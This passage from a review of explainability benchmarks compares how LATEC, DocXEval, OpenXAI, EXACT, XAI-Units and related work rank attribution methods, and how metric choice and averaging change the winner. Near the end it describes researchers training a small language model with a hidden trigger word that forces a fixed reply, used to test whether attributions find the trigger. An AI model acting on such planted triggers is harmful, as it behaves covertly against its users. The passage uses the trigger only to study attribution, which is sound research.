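Papers with Code had a much larger collection. It linked papers to their code and ranked methods by published results, including insertion and deletion scores for explanations of face-recognition models. Its owner, Meta, shut it down in July 2025. Codesota, a company that hopes to replace the site, reports in *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) that the old address now redirects to a Hugging Face page without the leaderboards. The data, including the evaluation tables, survive in Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, and volunteers have put copies online.

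In May 2026 an engineer at Hugging Face launched a new version of PapersWithCode. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reports that it had about 3,000 results after a week, starting with models in the company's own software library. AI agents extract the results from papers, and the engineer has been verifying them himself. The agents speed up collection, but they can extract only the settings that the papers report, and one person can check only so many results.

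Machine-collected tables already list scores without the settings needed to compare them. Wizwand's *attribution faithfulness* table has no column for settings, and its deletion scores range from 0.0613 to 68.12, presumably because some papers use fractions and others percentages. The surviving CelebA table also lacks a settings column. Readers can now sort it in the right direction, but to find out what replaced the deleted pixels, they would have to check each paper, which may not report it.

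## Ranking methods when metrics disagree

A complete record lets someone repeat a score, but it doesn't settle which explanation method to use when one metric ranks a method first and another ranks it eleventh. Klein and colleagues reviewed 18 earlier evaluations of image explanations and found contradictory conclusions about Grad-CAM. Such studies typically use only one or two metrics per property, so their results may depend on the choice of metrics. Klein and colleagues' benchmark, LATEC, uses many more metrics and measures how much they disagree.

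### Twenty metrics on the same explanations

LATEC scores 17 explanation methods with eleven faithfulness metrics, six robustness metrics and three complexity metrics. It covers three kinds of visual data: flat images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which record a shape as a set of points in space. For each kind, it uses three datasets and three types of network, two convolutional and one transformer. Three of the methods use a transformer's attention weights, which control how strongly each part of the input draws on the others, so they can't run on convolutional networks. Grad-CAM and two related methods were not adapted to point clouds. Excluding these pairings leaves 7,560 combinations of dataset, network, method and metric.

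Klein and colleagues computed 378,000 scores, using 50 inputs for each combination, and released them with 326,790 heatmaps. The heatmaps need a lot of storage because they have to stay in 64-bit precision. When the team rounded them to 32 bits, some became all zeros.

To rank the methods, they put each metric's scores on a common scale and took the median over the 50 inputs for every dataset and network. They then averaged these medians and ranked the methods, separately for each metric and kind of data. The method they recommend as a starting point is Expected Gradients, which other papers call GradientShap. These are its ranks among the 17 methods on images, for nine of the eleven faithfulness metrics:

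| Metric | What it measures | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | How early the output recovers as pixels return to a blurred image | 1 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Correlation between attributions and the drops from removing those features | 2 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Correlation between the size of attributions and the uncertainty of the output | 2 |
| Pixel flipping | How fast the output falls as small groups of pixels turn black | 4 |
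| ROAD | How fast accuracy falls when neighbouring pixels fill the gaps | 7 |
| Region perturbation | How fast the output falls as noise replaces square patches | 8 |
| IROF | How fast the output falls as whole image segments disappear | 9 |
| Sufficiency | Whether images with similar heatmaps get the same predicted class | 11 |
| Infidelity | Error in predicting how the output changes | 11 |

Expected Gradients ranked first of the 17 methods on insertion, eleventh on infidelity, and last on all three complexity metrics. A researcher who ran only insertion would therefore call it the best method.

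Ranks on the sufficiency metric deserve less weight than others. The metric needs several images with the same predicted class, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a sample of 50 or 100 images almost never contains enough images from the same class. Klein and colleagues compared each heatmap with the whole set of maps instead of a small batch, but their 1,000 images still average only about one per class.

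### Is the spread smaller than chance?

If every metric ranked 17 methods at random, the standard deviation of a method's ranks would be about 4.9, the square root of (17² − 1)/12. For each dataset and network, Klein and colleagues used Levene's test, which compares spreads, to check whether a method's ranks varied significantly less than random ones. They set the threshold at 10%, so about one in ten sets of random ranks would pass.

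On images, the metrics passed in a large majority of cases for Expected Gradients, Kernel SHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP, all of which approximate Shapley values. They passed in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM) and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. The amount of disagreement hardly depended on the dataset or network.

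The 27% probably overstates the agreement on faithfulness. It is an average over the three properties, weighted by the number of metrics for each, and the complexity metrics almost always agreed. These are 3 of the 20 metrics, so they could account for as many as 15 of the 27 percentage points. For occlusion, the faithfulness metrics never passed the test.

Agreement also doesn't mean that a method is good. The metrics agreed about Kernel SHAP largely because most of them ranked it near the bottom, with an average faithfulness rank of 14.3. A test on only three or six ranks can easily miss real agreement, so a failed test doesn't prove that the ranks are random.

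Klein and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to how the metrics work. Occlusion covers square patches of the image. It ranked 3rd on region perturbation, which also replaces square patches, but 16th on pixel flipping, which works in finer steps. Metrics with similar procedures, such as deletion, insertion and pixel flipping, tended to produce similar rankings. ROAD, which was designed to fix the out-of-distribution problem of such tests, was negatively correlated with them.

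### Which rankings carried over

Despite this, LATEC's rankings changed little between datasets of the same kind and, for most methods, between network types. A method that does well on one set of photographs is therefore a reasonable first choice for another. The comparison between datasets uses ranks averaged over metrics, so a user who relies on one metric should expect the rankings to vary more.

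Grad-CAM and its relatives transferred less well between networks, as did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and needs different rules for transformers.

Rankings changed much more between kinds of data. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM came 3rd of 14 for faithfulness on images and last on volumes. LIME's average faithfulness rank was 14.7 out of 17 on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, the best of any method there. Expected Gradients had an average faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14 on point clouds and came last of 11 on the convolutional networks, so Klein and colleagues' description of it as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness is too generous for point clouds.

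LIME's result may reflect its settings more than the method itself. The team divided each image into 196 squares and gave LIME only ten altered copies from which to estimate the importance of all 196. They tested other settings only for Expected Gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. However, LIME also had only ten copies for the point clouds, with about a thousand points to score, and came first. An explanation based on so little information seems unlikely to be the most faithful, so the point-cloud ranking needs an independent check.

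### A different winner on documents

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 methods with 17 metrics on four models that process receipts, forms, letters and other documents. It used eight datasets and three tasks: classifying a document, labelling each word (as a price, for example) and answering a question about the page. Two of the models use only the text and its word order. A third also uses the layout, and the fourth adds the page image.

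DocXEval ranked the methods separately for each dataset and model, then averaged the ranks. Many of the differences were not statistically significant. Occlusion, raw attention (a transformer's attention weights used as the attribution) and Integrated Gradients did best across the four properties tested, and DocXEval judged occlusion the most reliable overall. In LATEC, however, occlusion's average faithfulness rank on images was only 9.3 out of 17. GradientShap, the method LATEC recommends, was not among the top four for any property in DocXEval.

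Documents differ from photographs, but DocXEval's test setup also helps occlusion. Most of its metrics remove the same words and image patches as the explanation methods do, and replace them with the same values. Feature ablation, a method similar to occlusion, sets the attribution of each word or patch to the drop in output when it is removed. The faithfulness estimate correlates attributions with those same drops, so feature ablation should get a nearly perfect score whatever the model has learned. Feature ablation and occlusion did considerably outperform the other methods on this metric.

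The faithfulness metrics agreed with each other more than they did in LATEC. Five of them produced strongly correlated rankings, and a sixth correlated with these at around 0.5 to 0.65. Part of this agreement comes from how the metrics are designed. They remove features in the same way, and one of the five is calculated from the same curves as another.

Two metrics, Monotonicity and Infidelity, correlated with none of the others. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's output rises at every step as features are restored from least to most important, and 0 otherwise. Nearly every explanation got 0, because even a slight dip rules out a 1. Infidelity, which used random noise here, gave almost identical scores to all methods except the two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unsuitable for this setting. Including them in an average would add arbitrary ranks, because they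 would rank methods by meaningless differences in score.

The three leading methods also produced different explanations of the same model. For the model that uses all four kinds of information, the researchers took the most important 10% of features in each explanation and counted how many were image patches. On one large collection of scanned documents, the share was 18% for Integrated Gradients, 59% for occlusion and 83% for raw attention. Integrated Gradients and raw attention would therefore give opposite answers to whether the model relied mainly on the text or the image. A high rank means only that a method scored better than its competitors on these metrics, and highly ranked methods can still differ on what the model uses.

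### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) compared 13 explanation methods across eight networks, keeping the images, settings and software fixed. The networks were ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and seven newer ones, mostly transformers. The images were 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, and Quantus 0.6 computed the main metrics.

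The localisation rankings transferred poorly between networks. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM fell from first place on ResNet-50 to last on EfficientViT-B2. The highest point of its map lay inside the box around the object in 98% of photographs on ResNet-50 and 55% on EfficientViT-B2. The boxes are so large that a random point would fall inside them about 60% of the time.

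This may not contradict LATEC, which didn't test localisation or networks with linear attention and had already found that Grad-CAM transfers less well than other methods. The correlation of 0.35 may also exaggerate the instability. Eight of the eleven methods scored between 92% and 98% on ResNet-50, so differences of one or two points determined much of the order.

Replacing one localisation metric with another also changed which method scored best. Nishankar and colleagues measured what share of the attribution fell inside the object's exact outline, for the gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family. On this metric, VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. In the three cases where Grad-CAM had scored perfectly on the box test, 51% to 60% of its attribution fell inside the outline.

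The team found no evidence that any method was better than another on faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57). They used the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each network and checks whether their average ranks differ more than expected by chance.

The settings explain much of this. To save time, the researchers used only 20 random subsets of 224 pixels per image, instead of the usual 100 subsets. A correlation calculated from 20 unrelated pairs of numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23 around zero. The scores for individual images varied by 0.22 to 0.25, almost exactly as much as they would if the attributions were unrelated to the output. DocXEval used 200 subsets, each with 20% to 60% of the words and patches, and the same metric gave similar rankings at every subset size and agreed well with other faithfulness metrics.

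The average ranks also leave out computing time. Occlusion, which ranked first on documents, took 11 seconds per image in this comparison, while SmoothGrad took 0.02 seconds. A hospital that explains a few scans a day could accept that delay, but a company that explains every prediction probably couldn't.

### How averaging picks the winner

A benchmark that wants one overall winner has to combine its metrics, and the method of combining can decide the result. Suppose two explanation methods, P and Q, have scores on three metrics, all with higher scores being better:

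| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean score | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 3.9 | **1.33** |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 | **20.3** | 1.67 |

Q has the better mean score because metric 3 has much larger values than the other two. If metric 3 is a percentage and someone rewrites it as a fraction (0.1 and 0.6), the mean scores become 0.6 for P and 0.5 for Q, so P ranks above Q even though the explanations haven't changed.

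Ranks avoid this problem because they don't depend on units, which is why all three benchmarks use them. But they discard the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.5. They also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. P beats Q on two of the three metrics. Now add two weaker methods, R and S, so that metrics 1 and 2 give the order P, Q, R, S and metric 3 gives Q, R, S, P:

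| Method | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 1 | **1.67** |
| R | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

Q now has the better mean rank, although neither P nor Q has changed and P still beats Q on two metrics. The new methods pushed P from second to fourth on metric 3 but did not change Q's ranks. Elections that use the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their place on each ballot, have the same weakness. A developer could exploit this weakness by choosing which competing methods to include.

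The other methods in a comparison can also affect tests of significance. Nishankar and colleagues followed the Friedman test with a comparison of mean ranks. With 11 methods ranked, two counted as different only if their mean ranks were more than 5.34 places apart. Whether P and Q are that far apart can depend on the other nine methods. Saifullah and colleagues compared each pair of methods directly, so the test statistic for P and Q used only their own scores.

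However, direct comparisons don't always produce a winner. If three metrics rank three methods as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then A beats B on two metrics, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two.

The order of combining and ranking also affects the result. Klein and colleagues combine scores across datasets before ranking, whereas Saifullah and colleagues rank on each dataset first. If P scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 on three datasets and Q scores 0.5 on each, P has the higher average but Q ranks first on two of the three. Combining scores before ranking suits someone who cares about large gains, while ranking on each dataset first suits someone who wants a method that does better on most datasets.

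Finally, an average gives extra weight to any property that several similar metrics measure. Three of LATEC's six robustness metrics are versions of relative stability and rank the methods almost identically. On images, raw attention came 2nd on all three, while Integrated Gradients came 11th, 12th and 12th. On the local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity, Integrated Gradients came 1st and raw attention came 10th and 9th. Over all six metrics, raw attention has the better average rank, 6.5 against 8.3. If the three versions of relative stability count as one metric, Integrated Gradients has the better average rank, 6.7 against 8.8.

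On images, Expected Gradients ranked first for robustness only on the same three metrics. Nishankar and colleagues measured robustness with max-sensitivity alone, and GradientShap scored significantly worse on it than RISE, the best method.

### Noise or different properties

Averaging makes sense if the metrics are noisy measurements of one property. Several thermometers in the same room will give slightly different readings, and their average is probably closer to the truth than any one of them, provided their errors are independent. If metrics work the same way, LATEC is right to use as many as possible, and disagreement among them is a reason to collect more data.

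Some of the disagreement looks like noise. For example, faithfulness correlation is noisy when computed with 20 subsets, which is easy to fix by using more. The strong correlations in DocXEval also fit this view, although they are partly due to the metrics sharing a procedure.

But noise can't explain all of the disagreement. It would make two measurements of the same property correlate weakly, not negatively, yet ROAD and pixel flipping ranked methods in partly opposite orders in LATEC. Occlusion ranks well on region perturbation because of how the two procedures work, and running the metrics on more images wouldn't remove that effect. The metrics also disagreed on the earlier three-feature model, which had no randomness.

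If metrics measure different properties, averaging them involves an unstated choice about how much each property matters. LATEC's average faithfulness rank, for example, weights eleven metrics equally. A method that scores best on deletion but poorly on the other metrics may be the right choice for someone who wants to know which pixels a network needs, and the average would hide this.

The evidence suggests that disagreement between repeated runs or close variants of one metric is noise, while metrics with different procedures disagree because they measure different things or have different biases. Benchmark developers can check which explanation applies by rerunning each metric with more random samples and more inputs. If the disagreement shrinks, it was noise, and averaging will help. If it persists, they should report the metrics separately.

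Klein and colleagues partly address this by publishing the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks alongside the individual ranks. A large standard deviation shows that the metrics disagree about a method, which the average alone would hide. One attention-based method, for example, ranked first on pixel flipping, region perturbation and ROAD but last on sufficiency. Sufficiency works poorly on ImageNet, so a reader could reasonably ignore that last place, but would need the individual ranks to see which metric produced it.

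## Benchmarks with known answers

Faithfulness metrics can keep disagreeing because none of them has a correct attribution to check against. Some benchmark developers supply one by building the data, the model or both, so that they know in advance which features matter. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that this known answer can list either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that the trained model uses. The two lists match only if the model has learned the rule that generated the data.

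### When the model learns another rule

The datasets in XAI-Bench imitate common statistical distributions, from which its developers derive the correct attributions. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer objected to this kind of test in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, their 2021 paper on networks that classify graphs (sets of nodes joined by links). *OpenXAI* illustrates the objection with four features. The labels depend only on A and B, but C is correlated with A, and D with B. A model can use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly identifies C and D then gets the worst possible score, because the answer key lists A and B.

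In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found a second rule of this kind in three of four synthetic graph datasets. In one, only the graphs in class 1 contain a 3 × 3 grid of nodes, so the official explanation is the grid. But the grid also raises the average number of links per node. The average is at most 1.93 in graphs without a grid and at least 2.20 in graphs with one, so a model can classify every graph correctly from this average alone. Under this rule, the correct explanation is the nodes with more than three links.

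The team trained three types of network, and all of them classified every graph correctly. For one type, GESN, they computed explanations with Integrated Gradients and CAM, a simpler relative of Grad-CAM. The explanations scored 0.70 to 0.81 against the official answers across the three datasets, on a scale where random explanations get about 0.5 and perfect ones get 1. They scored 0.987 to 1 against the second rule, so someone who had only the official answers would have wrongly blamed the explanation methods for the lower scores.

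The link counts prove that the second rule exists, but which network used it is less certain, because Fontanesi and colleagues infer this from the explanations themselves. Integrated Gradients also scored 1 against the second rule for a network they think had learned the official one. They suspect the method favours well-connected nodes in these datasets. CAM separates the networks better. On the grid dataset, its explanations of one network scored 1 against the official rule and 0.73 against the second, while its explanations of GESN scored 0.81 and 1.

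*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes two more problems. The trained model may predict poorly and never have learned the official rule. And in some datasets, picking a random node or link can recover the official explanation, so a high score is weak evidence that an explanation method works.

More recent benchmarks still have the first problem. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) proposes eleven tabular datasets whose labels follow known rules. Moustafa chose them by training a standard model on each of 4,082 candidates and picking datasets across the full range of performance. The overall fidelity score gives more weight to the harder datasets, where the known answers are least trustworthy because the model is least likely to have learned the rules.

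### OpenXAI's guarantee

OpenXAI, by Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, includes seven real datasets and one synthetic dataset, with a logistic regression and a small neural network for each. It compares six attribution methods and a random control. Its developers responded to Faber and colleagues' objection with a new data generator, SynthGauss.

By default, the generator places points with 20 features in ten well-separated clusters. Within a cluster, the features vary independently, so none can serve as a proxy for another. For each cluster, the generator gives every feature a 25% chance of influencing the label and assigns random weights to the features it selects. The main text of *OpenXAI* claims that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the known answers.

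The theorem in the appendix is narrower because it covers only the most accurate model. The two models supplied with the synthetic data classify 82% and 90% of test points correctly. The less accurate one, the logistic regression, cannot reproduce how the correct answer changes from cluster to cluster, because it has a single list of coefficients for the whole dataset.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that a model using the wrong features would be less accurate than one using the right ones. Accuracy measures only whether labels are correct, so if all the points in a cluster have the same label, a model can be perfectly accurate there just by recognising the cluster.

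The features are also not independent across the whole dataset. Each cluster's centre has a value of 6 on one feature and 0 on the others, so a point with a 6 on the first feature will rarely have a 6 on the second. A model needs these features to determine which cluster's rule applies, yet each has a 75% chance of counting as irrelevant in the answer key. A slight change to such a feature would not affect the output, but replacing it with 0 would move the point out of its cluster. The generator prevents one feature from duplicating another, which addresses the simplest form of the objection, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer key describes the model.

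The published scores don't depend on this guarantee, because they don't use the generated answers. According to the appendix, the reference explanation is the logistic regression's coefficients. The scores on the synthetic data confirm this, because the plain gradient matches the reference perfectly. The gradient always ranks the features of a logistic regression in the same order, so it could not match perfectly if the reference changed between clusters. The paper reports no comparison with known answers for the neural networks, which have no such coefficients. OpenXAI's reported answers are therefore true of the model, but only for a type of model whose coefficients can be read directly.

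### Two right answers for a linear model

Six of OpenXAI's metrics compare an explanation with the reference. Feature agreement takes the K most important features from each and measures the share that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. Rank correlation compares the order of all the features, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both.

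PGI and PGU need no reference. PGI adds slight noise to the most important features and measures how much the prediction changes, so a higher score is better. PGU does the same with the unimportant features, so a lower score is better. The last three metrics measure robustness. OpenXAI also compares scores between groups, such as men and women, to check whether explanations are less reliable for one group.

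The HELOC dataset contains 9,871 homeowners' applications for credit, and the model predicts whether they will repay. These are the scores for the logistic regression, averaged over 1,000 applications:

| Method | Feature agreement | PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.046 |
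| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.039 |

SHAP does barely better than random numbers, but this is not alarming because SHAP values and coefficients estimate different quantities. Suppose a model computes f = 2a + b, both features average 0, and an applicant has a = 0.1 and b = 3. The gradient is (2, 1), which is how much the output rises when each feature increases by one unit. The SHAP values are (0.2, 3), which is how much each feature contributed to moving this applicant's output from the average of 0 to 3.2. Feature a has the larger coefficient but contributed little because the applicant is close to average on it.

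Both attributions are correct. An applicant who can raise either feature by one unit should use the gradient, which shows that raising a increases the score more. SHAP is more useful to an applicant who wants to know why their score is so far above average, because it attributes most of the difference to b. But the reference is (2, 1), so with K = 1 the gradient has a feature agreement of 1 and SHAP has 0.

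The HELOC scores show the same split between methods. SmoothGrad and LIME estimate slopes near the applicant, so their results are close to the coefficients. Gradient times input includes the applicant's values, as SHAP does, and the two score almost the same. Integrated Gradients normally includes those values too, but OpenXAI omits the final multiplication by the input, which leaves only the average slope. With that multiplication and a baseline of 0, it would rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as gradient times input does, and its feature agreement would fall from 1.000 to 0.205.

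PGI seems to confirm the ranking without using the coefficients, but its perturbations are small, which favours slopes, as it does for infidelity. Even so, the order is not fixed, since for the neural network trained on German credit records, gradient times input (0.065) and SHAP (0.063) had a better PGI than the plain gradient (0.056).

The random control also reveals a discrepancy in how OpenXAI computed these scores. According to the appendix, feature agreement is averaged over every possible K. With 23 features, a random ranking should share K/23 of its top K features with the reference, which averages 0.52 over all K. The reported score is 0.149, close to the 0.152 expected from averaging over only K = 1 to 6. The random scores on the other datasets fit a similar cut-off at about a quarter of the features, so the published scores probably measure agreement only at the top of each ranking.

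### Features that help without being associated with the class

The EXACT platform takes its known answers from the data. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes images that each contain a shape made of four blocks on a noisy background. In the basic version, the model must tell a T in one corner from an L in the opposite corner, and the correct explanation is the pixels of the two shapes. Another dataset contains brain scans with artificial lesions that are either round or irregular.

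Clark and colleagues object to explanations that highlight suppressor variables, which improve a model's predictions but have no association with the target themselves. In a simple case, a target z is unrelated to a disturbance d. The model receives two inputs, a = z + d and b = d, and computes a − b, which equals z. Without b, the model would do much worse. For example, if z and d vary equally, a alone explains only half of the variation in z. Yet b is independent of z, so b alone doesn't help predict the target.

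The gradient of this model, (1, −1), describes it correctly, since the model depends as strongly on b as on a. But only a is important under EXACT's definition. The gradient therefore scores ½ on importance mass accuracy, the platform's name for relevance mass, if its signs are dropped. The attribution (1, 0) scores 1, although it describes a model that returns a and would have output 7 instead of 2.

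Whether b belongs in the explanation depends on the reader, as with age in Haufe and colleagues' blood-pressure example. An engineer needs to know about b, because a faulty sensor for it could ruin every prediction. Clark and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a model with several inputs without knowing how the data are distributed. They also argue that tests against the data should come before tests of faithfulness and robustness, which can favour explanations that highlight suppressors. The example of b supports their first point, because you can't tell from the −1 on b how b relates to z. But the example doesn't show that highlighting b is a mistake about the model.

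EXACT's other two metrics are precision, the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie in the shape, and a measure of how far the attribution would have to move to cover the shape evenly. If a network uses only part of the shape, Clark and colleagues consider an explanation that shows only that part equally correct. Such an explanation can score lower on both of these metrics, but not on importance mass accuracy.

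Earlier experiments on these datasets covered up to 16 explanation methods. Clark and colleagues report that popular methods often struggled to beat random controls and could do worse than simple edge detectors. They give no scores for individual methods, so the paper doesn't show which ones failed or by how much. A low score may mean either that the method highlighted pixels the network ignores, or that it correctly highlighted suppressors the network uses.

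The backgrounds could help separate these causes. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel in some images and smoothed in others. Smoothing means that pixels beside the shape contain information about the noise underneath it, which makes them suppressors. If a method scores well on independent noise but badly on smoothed noise, suppressors are a likely reason. If it scores badly on both, it probably has a different problem.

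### Models built by hand

Setting a model's weights by hand also ensures that the answer is true of the model. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs synthetic datasets with small networks that each show one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum or an interaction between two features. The name comes from unit tests, which check one piece of a program at a time.

For most of these models, a feature's correct attribution is the change in output when that feature is set to 0. In a linear model, this is the feature's weight times its value, so for f = 2a + b at (0.1, 3), the correct answer is (0.2, 3). SHAP matches it exactly, while the plain gradient has a mean squared error of 3.62. When the same two explanations are compared with OpenXAI's reference instead, the gradient scores better than SHAP.

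When features interact, even complete knowledge of a model doesn't determine a single correct attribution. In one XAI-Units test, a feature c can cancel the effect of another feature x. A simplified version of the model returns x if c is 0, and 0 if c is 1. At x = 1 and c = 1, the output is 0. XAI-Units sets c to 0 first, which raises the output to 1, and then sets x to 0, which lowers it back to 0. So x gets 1 and c gets −1. If x is set to 0 first, the output never changes and both get 0. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives x ½ and c −½. All three results follow from the same model, and XAI-Units uses the first as the correct answer. In another test, where c changes the weight on x, XAI-Units removes x first.

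The developers also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. The table gives the mean squared error for two tests, averaged over five runs. Lower errors are better.

| Method | Cancelling features, hand-built | Cancelling features, trained | Interacting features, hand-built | Interacting features, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | **0.000** | 0.089 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | **0.060** | **0.000** | 0.084 |
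| Sampled Shapley values | **0.055** | 0.068 | 0.073 | **0.074** |
| LIME (lasso version) | 0.092 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.128 | 0.131 |

On the hand-built models with cancelling features, the gradient methods had three times the error of the sampled Shapley values. Lee and colleagues explain that the cancellation pushes the gradients to zero, so both features get an attribution of 0. In the simplified example, these attributions have an error of 1, compared with ¼ for the Shapley value. On the trained networks, the errors were similar (0.060 and 0.068), and the difference is well within the variation between runs. The researchers suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish.

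The scores for trained networks mix errors in the explanation with errors in the network, because the known answers still come from the hand-built models. The networks trained on cancelling features had a mean squared error of 0.160 in their own predictions, so they had not learned the intended behaviour exactly. Some of the apparent error in their explanations may therefore come from the networks.

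The hand-built models were most useful for finding a programming mistake. In one test, some inputs cannot affect the predicted class, so their attributions should be 0. Every method gave them 0 except DeepLIFT, whose error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum's version of DeepLIFT applies a normalisation step in a different place from the one DeepLIFT's inventors recommend. After they corrected this, the error fell to 0. On trained networks, the uncorrected code had an error of only 0.002, so a benchmark without hand-built models would probably have missed the fault. This test also avoids the arguments about how to define importance, since an input that can't affect the result has 0 importance under almost any definition.

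The image tests in XAI-Units use a mask around the foreground shape as the known answer instead of deriving it from a hand-built model, so they have the same weakness as localisation metrics. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, about half of the attribution for a convolutional network fell inside the mask, compared with about 95% when shapes and backgrounds were balanced. In the first case, the network had probably learned to use the background.

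### Answers measured on the trained model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues train a model in the usual way and then find the answers by experiment. They start from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose species depends on the form of the beak, wings, tail and other parts. Because a program draws the birds, it can remove a wing and draw the background that was behind it. The importance of a part is the resulting drop in the model's output:

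importance of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

The training data for the original birds include some with missing parts, so the altered pictures are not out of distribution. Faber and colleagues' objection does not apply either, because the approach measures how each part affects the model's output, whatever rule the model has learned and even if the model is inaccurate.

The researchers turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and then into time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point on the outline. For tables, they used three features that vary in steps of 0.01 and defined a feature's importance as the change in output when that feature falls by one step. They scored explanations by similarity, meaning their overlap with the known answer after both are scaled to sum to 1.

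| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.378 | – | **0.980** |
| Integrated Gradients | **0.380** | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | **0.380** | – | 0.636 |
| RISE | 0.343 | **0.522** | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LORE, which derives importance from decision rules | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series (better of two variants) | – | 0.424 | – |

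The plain gradient scores almost perfectly on tables because the correct answer is defined as the effect of changing each input by 0.01, which is almost exactly the slope times 0.01. For f = 2a + b, the answer would be (0.02, 0.01), which is proportional to the gradient, (2, 1). The gradient's similarity to the answer is therefore 1, while SHAP's values, (0.2, 3), would get only 0.40. A larger step could have favoured a different method.

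On images, the experiment removes a whole wing or beak, and the gradient loses its advantage. On a second metric, which checks whether important areas score higher than randomly chosen ones, the gradient scored 0.500, no better than a random map. LIME had the best score on this metric, 0.932, but the worst similarity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to the way LIME divides the picture into segments, which separates the bird from the background without identifying the right parts of the bird. They also suggest that Kernel SHAP failed on time series because it treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as an independent feature.

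As with occlusion and infidelity, a method that removed the same parts would get a perfect score. The image benchmark therefore tests how closely other methods approximate part removal when they don't know where the parts are. It also has the same flaw as the earlier example of the two loan guarantors. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, the known answer gives both an importance of 0.

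The benchmarks' definitions lead to different answers for the two small models discussed above:

| Benchmark | What the answer is true of | 2a + b at (0.1, 3) | a − b at (7, 5), with b a suppressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenXAI, as reported | The model's coefficients | (2, 1) | (1, −1) |
| EXACT | The data | Every feature associated with the class | Only a |
| XAI-Units | The model when a feature becomes 0 | (0.2, 3) | (7, −5) |
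| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, tables | The model when a feature falls by 0.01 | (0.02, 0.01) | (0.01, −0.01) |

### Whether the results carry over

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a method's performance on hand-built networks may not represent its performance on real ones, and their comparison with trained networks provides some evidence for this concern. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues want synthetic tests to complement evaluations on real applications. A bank that uses logistic regression doesn't have this problem because its model closely resembles the one in OpenXAI, but it can read the coefficients directly and doesn't need an explanation method to recover them.

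A method's failure on a small model is better evidence of how it will perform on larger ones than its success is. If a method is supposed to work on any network, one clear counterexample refutes that claim, and a fault like the one in Captum can affect a large network as well as a small one. Almost every method in XAI-Units succeeded on a weighted sum of ten features, but that is weak evidence that they would succeed on a photograph in which thousands of pixels interact.

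A possible compromise is to train one known behaviour into a realistic model. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, to reply with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". A good attribution should give that word most of the importance. They also made a second version with stronger training on the trigger. Five attribution methods ranked in the same order on both versions, with removing one word at a time the best and Integrated Gradients the worst. This suggests that rankings can transfer between closely related models.

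The scores themselves did not carry over between versions. The score for removing one word at a time was 0.078 on the first version and 1.000 on the second. The stronger training also damaged the model, which solved only 8% of a set of school maths problems, compared with about 50% for the original. The second version therefore made the test much clearer but the model less realistic. Even in the first version, researchers know which words the model relied on only for prompts that contain the trigger word.

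## Testing the metrics themselves

A hand-built model can test both explanation methods and metrics. In the earlier model 3a + 2b + c, with every feature at 1, the attribution (3, 2, 1) gives the true effect of removing each feature, and (6, 4, 2) doubles every effect. One-at-a-time infidelity is a perfect 0 for the first attribution and worse (higher) for the second, but the deletion area is 7 for both.

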